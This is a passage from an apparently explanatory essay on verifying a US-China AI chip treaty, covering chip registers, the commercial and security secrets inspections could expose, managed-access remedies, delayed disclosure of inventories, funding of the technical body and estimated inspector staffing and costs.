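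The two timetables are hard to reconcile if a treaty has to verify from the first day how chips are used, but they fit better if it starts with how many chips there are and where they are. Inspectors could begin checking the register after 120 days, using serial numbers and visits, while engineers spent the following years working on the equipment for checking workloads. Until that equipment is ready, the treaty would have to rely on resident inspectors, slow connections or switched-off chips.

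### What an inspection could give away

Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, because an inspector who opens a rack can see how many chips share a board and how the operator cools and connects them. The connections are especially sensitive for Google, which designs its own links between TPUs. Even a list of ECIDs can reveal something about production, because the lot and wafer numbers in it show which batches the chips came from.

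A competitor could use a site-by-site inventory to see how much capacity a company has and where it is growing. Investors would also pay for that information, so inspectors would need rules against trading shares in the companies they audit. In a shared building, an inspector may walk past other companies' equipment. Equinix may have hundreds of customers in a single building, and its customers include banks, hospitals and emergency call centres.

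A rival who obtained a power trace detailed enough for Kimpson and colleagues' method could see when a large training run began and stopped, and whether it was interrupted. That could help the rival guess when a new model would be ready.

A rival state could use a register of chips to choose targets. The draft treaty allows states to sabotage or destroy AI hardware as a last resort, and Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that chips in known places are easier to disable. The largest campuses are already public, so the register would mainly reveal small halls and military sites. The START I nuclear treaty dealt with a similar problem by putting the coordinates and site diagrams in a classified agreement.

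Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, inspectors reviewing training code and data could not take storage devices or data out of the building. But the technical body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. China would therefore get the full register of American TPUs, including serial numbers, and the United States would get the register of Huawei's chips. The rule is meant to let each government make its own check, but companies would have to assume that their competitors might eventually see the data.

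### Managed access and other remedies

Chemical-weapons inspectors already work under managed access, which lets a site protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. Site staff may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers or limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms, which the inspectors choose at random. In return, the staff must answer the inspectors' questions in another way.

In a TPU hall, the operator could cover the network switches and customers' labels but leave the chips' boards and serial numbers visible. If an inspector suspected that a cover hid more accelerators, the operator could lift a few covers of the inspector's choice, or let the inspector measure the power going into the covered equipment. The operator should not decide alone which racks are too sensitive to open, because it could hide undeclared chips in them. The draft treaty has this problem at military and intelligence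 sites, where it would give foreign inspectors less access and use more automated checks.

Other records can stay in the building. The operator and the packaging plant could bring their lists of ECIDs to a computer that both sides had examined and that had no outside connection. The computer would output the number of matches and the details of any unmatched chips, and the inspectors would then wipe it. In the earlier example of 4,000,000 chips, the inspectors would leave with the 14,000 unmatched entries from the two lists, but not with either complete list.

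The same arrangement would work for power readings. A computer at the site could analyse the detailed recording and send out only alarms, while both sides kept the recording under seal in case of a dispute. Sending monthly averages would protect the operator's plans better, but it would remove the regular fluctuations in power use that reveal training.

A regulator could publish the total number of accelerators in a country without naming sites or owners, but an inspector would still need the individual entries. The published total would protect each company's number only if enough companies contributed to it. If a country had only two operators, each could subtract its own chips from the total and learn the other's number.

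An operator could also commit to its full inventory now and reveal it later. It would publish a hash of the inventory, built like the fingerprint Cankaya proposes for TSMC's records. During a visit, it would reveal only the entries for the racks the inspectors picked. For a sample of 296 racks from a fleet of 15,625, that is about 2% of the inventory. The operator would reveal the rest after, say, six years, when most of the chips would be obsolete.

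Opening records late could reveal that an operator had lied, but not in time to stop a hidden project. It is most useful for details that inspectors rarely need immediately, such as which customer used each rack. The operator would have to keep the records safe, and a lost record would have to count as a treaty violation, because an operator with something to hide might lose it deliberately.

All these methods depend partly on the people who use them. Scher and colleagues note that IAEA staff have confidentiality duties and face criminal penalties for leaks. A chip inspectorate could adopt the same rules and divide its work so that no inspector saw both a customer list and the network design. Inspectors from a rival state are harder to punish, because they can go home and their government may have asked for the leak.

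### Who pays, and how much

An auditor that an operator hires and can dismiss has a reason to overlook problems. Operators could instead pay a fee to the regulator, which would assign the auditors and change them every few years. The regulator could also bar auditors from selling other services to the same operator or taking a job there soon after an audit. Government inspectors need similar limits on later employment, since a hyperscaler can offer them much higher pay.

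Under the draft treaty, the members of the Executive Council would fund the technical body, so operators could not directly control its income. But the Council adopts the budget by consensus, so either the United States or China could weaken inspections by refusing to agree to the next budget, without withdrawing from the treaty. Funding the body several years in advance, or automatically renewing the last budget, would reduce this risk.

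No inspectorate for AI chips exists, so any staffing figure is an estimate. For the earlier fleet of a million chips at 25 sites, nine surprise visits to each site a year would take 900 working weeks if four inspectors spent a week on each visit, including travel. At 45 working weeks a year, that is 20 inspectors. Continuous monitoring would need more people, because keeping one person on duty at a site at all hours takes about five employees, or about 125 for 25 sites.

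At $200,000 each, the 145 employees would cost $29 million a year, or $29 per chip. That is about 0.24% of the $12 billion that a million seventh-generation TPUs would cost. This excludes meters, laboratories, analysts and the trusted computers for repeating workloads, which could easily cost more than the staff.

Finding enough qualified people may be harder than finding the money. The 145 employees would cover only one operator, yet they would equal about half of the IAEA's 280 active inspectors in 2021. An inspectorate could save staff by using cameras at quiet sites and sending people mainly when a door opened. The IAEA already works this way, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals worldwide, according to Scher and colleagues.
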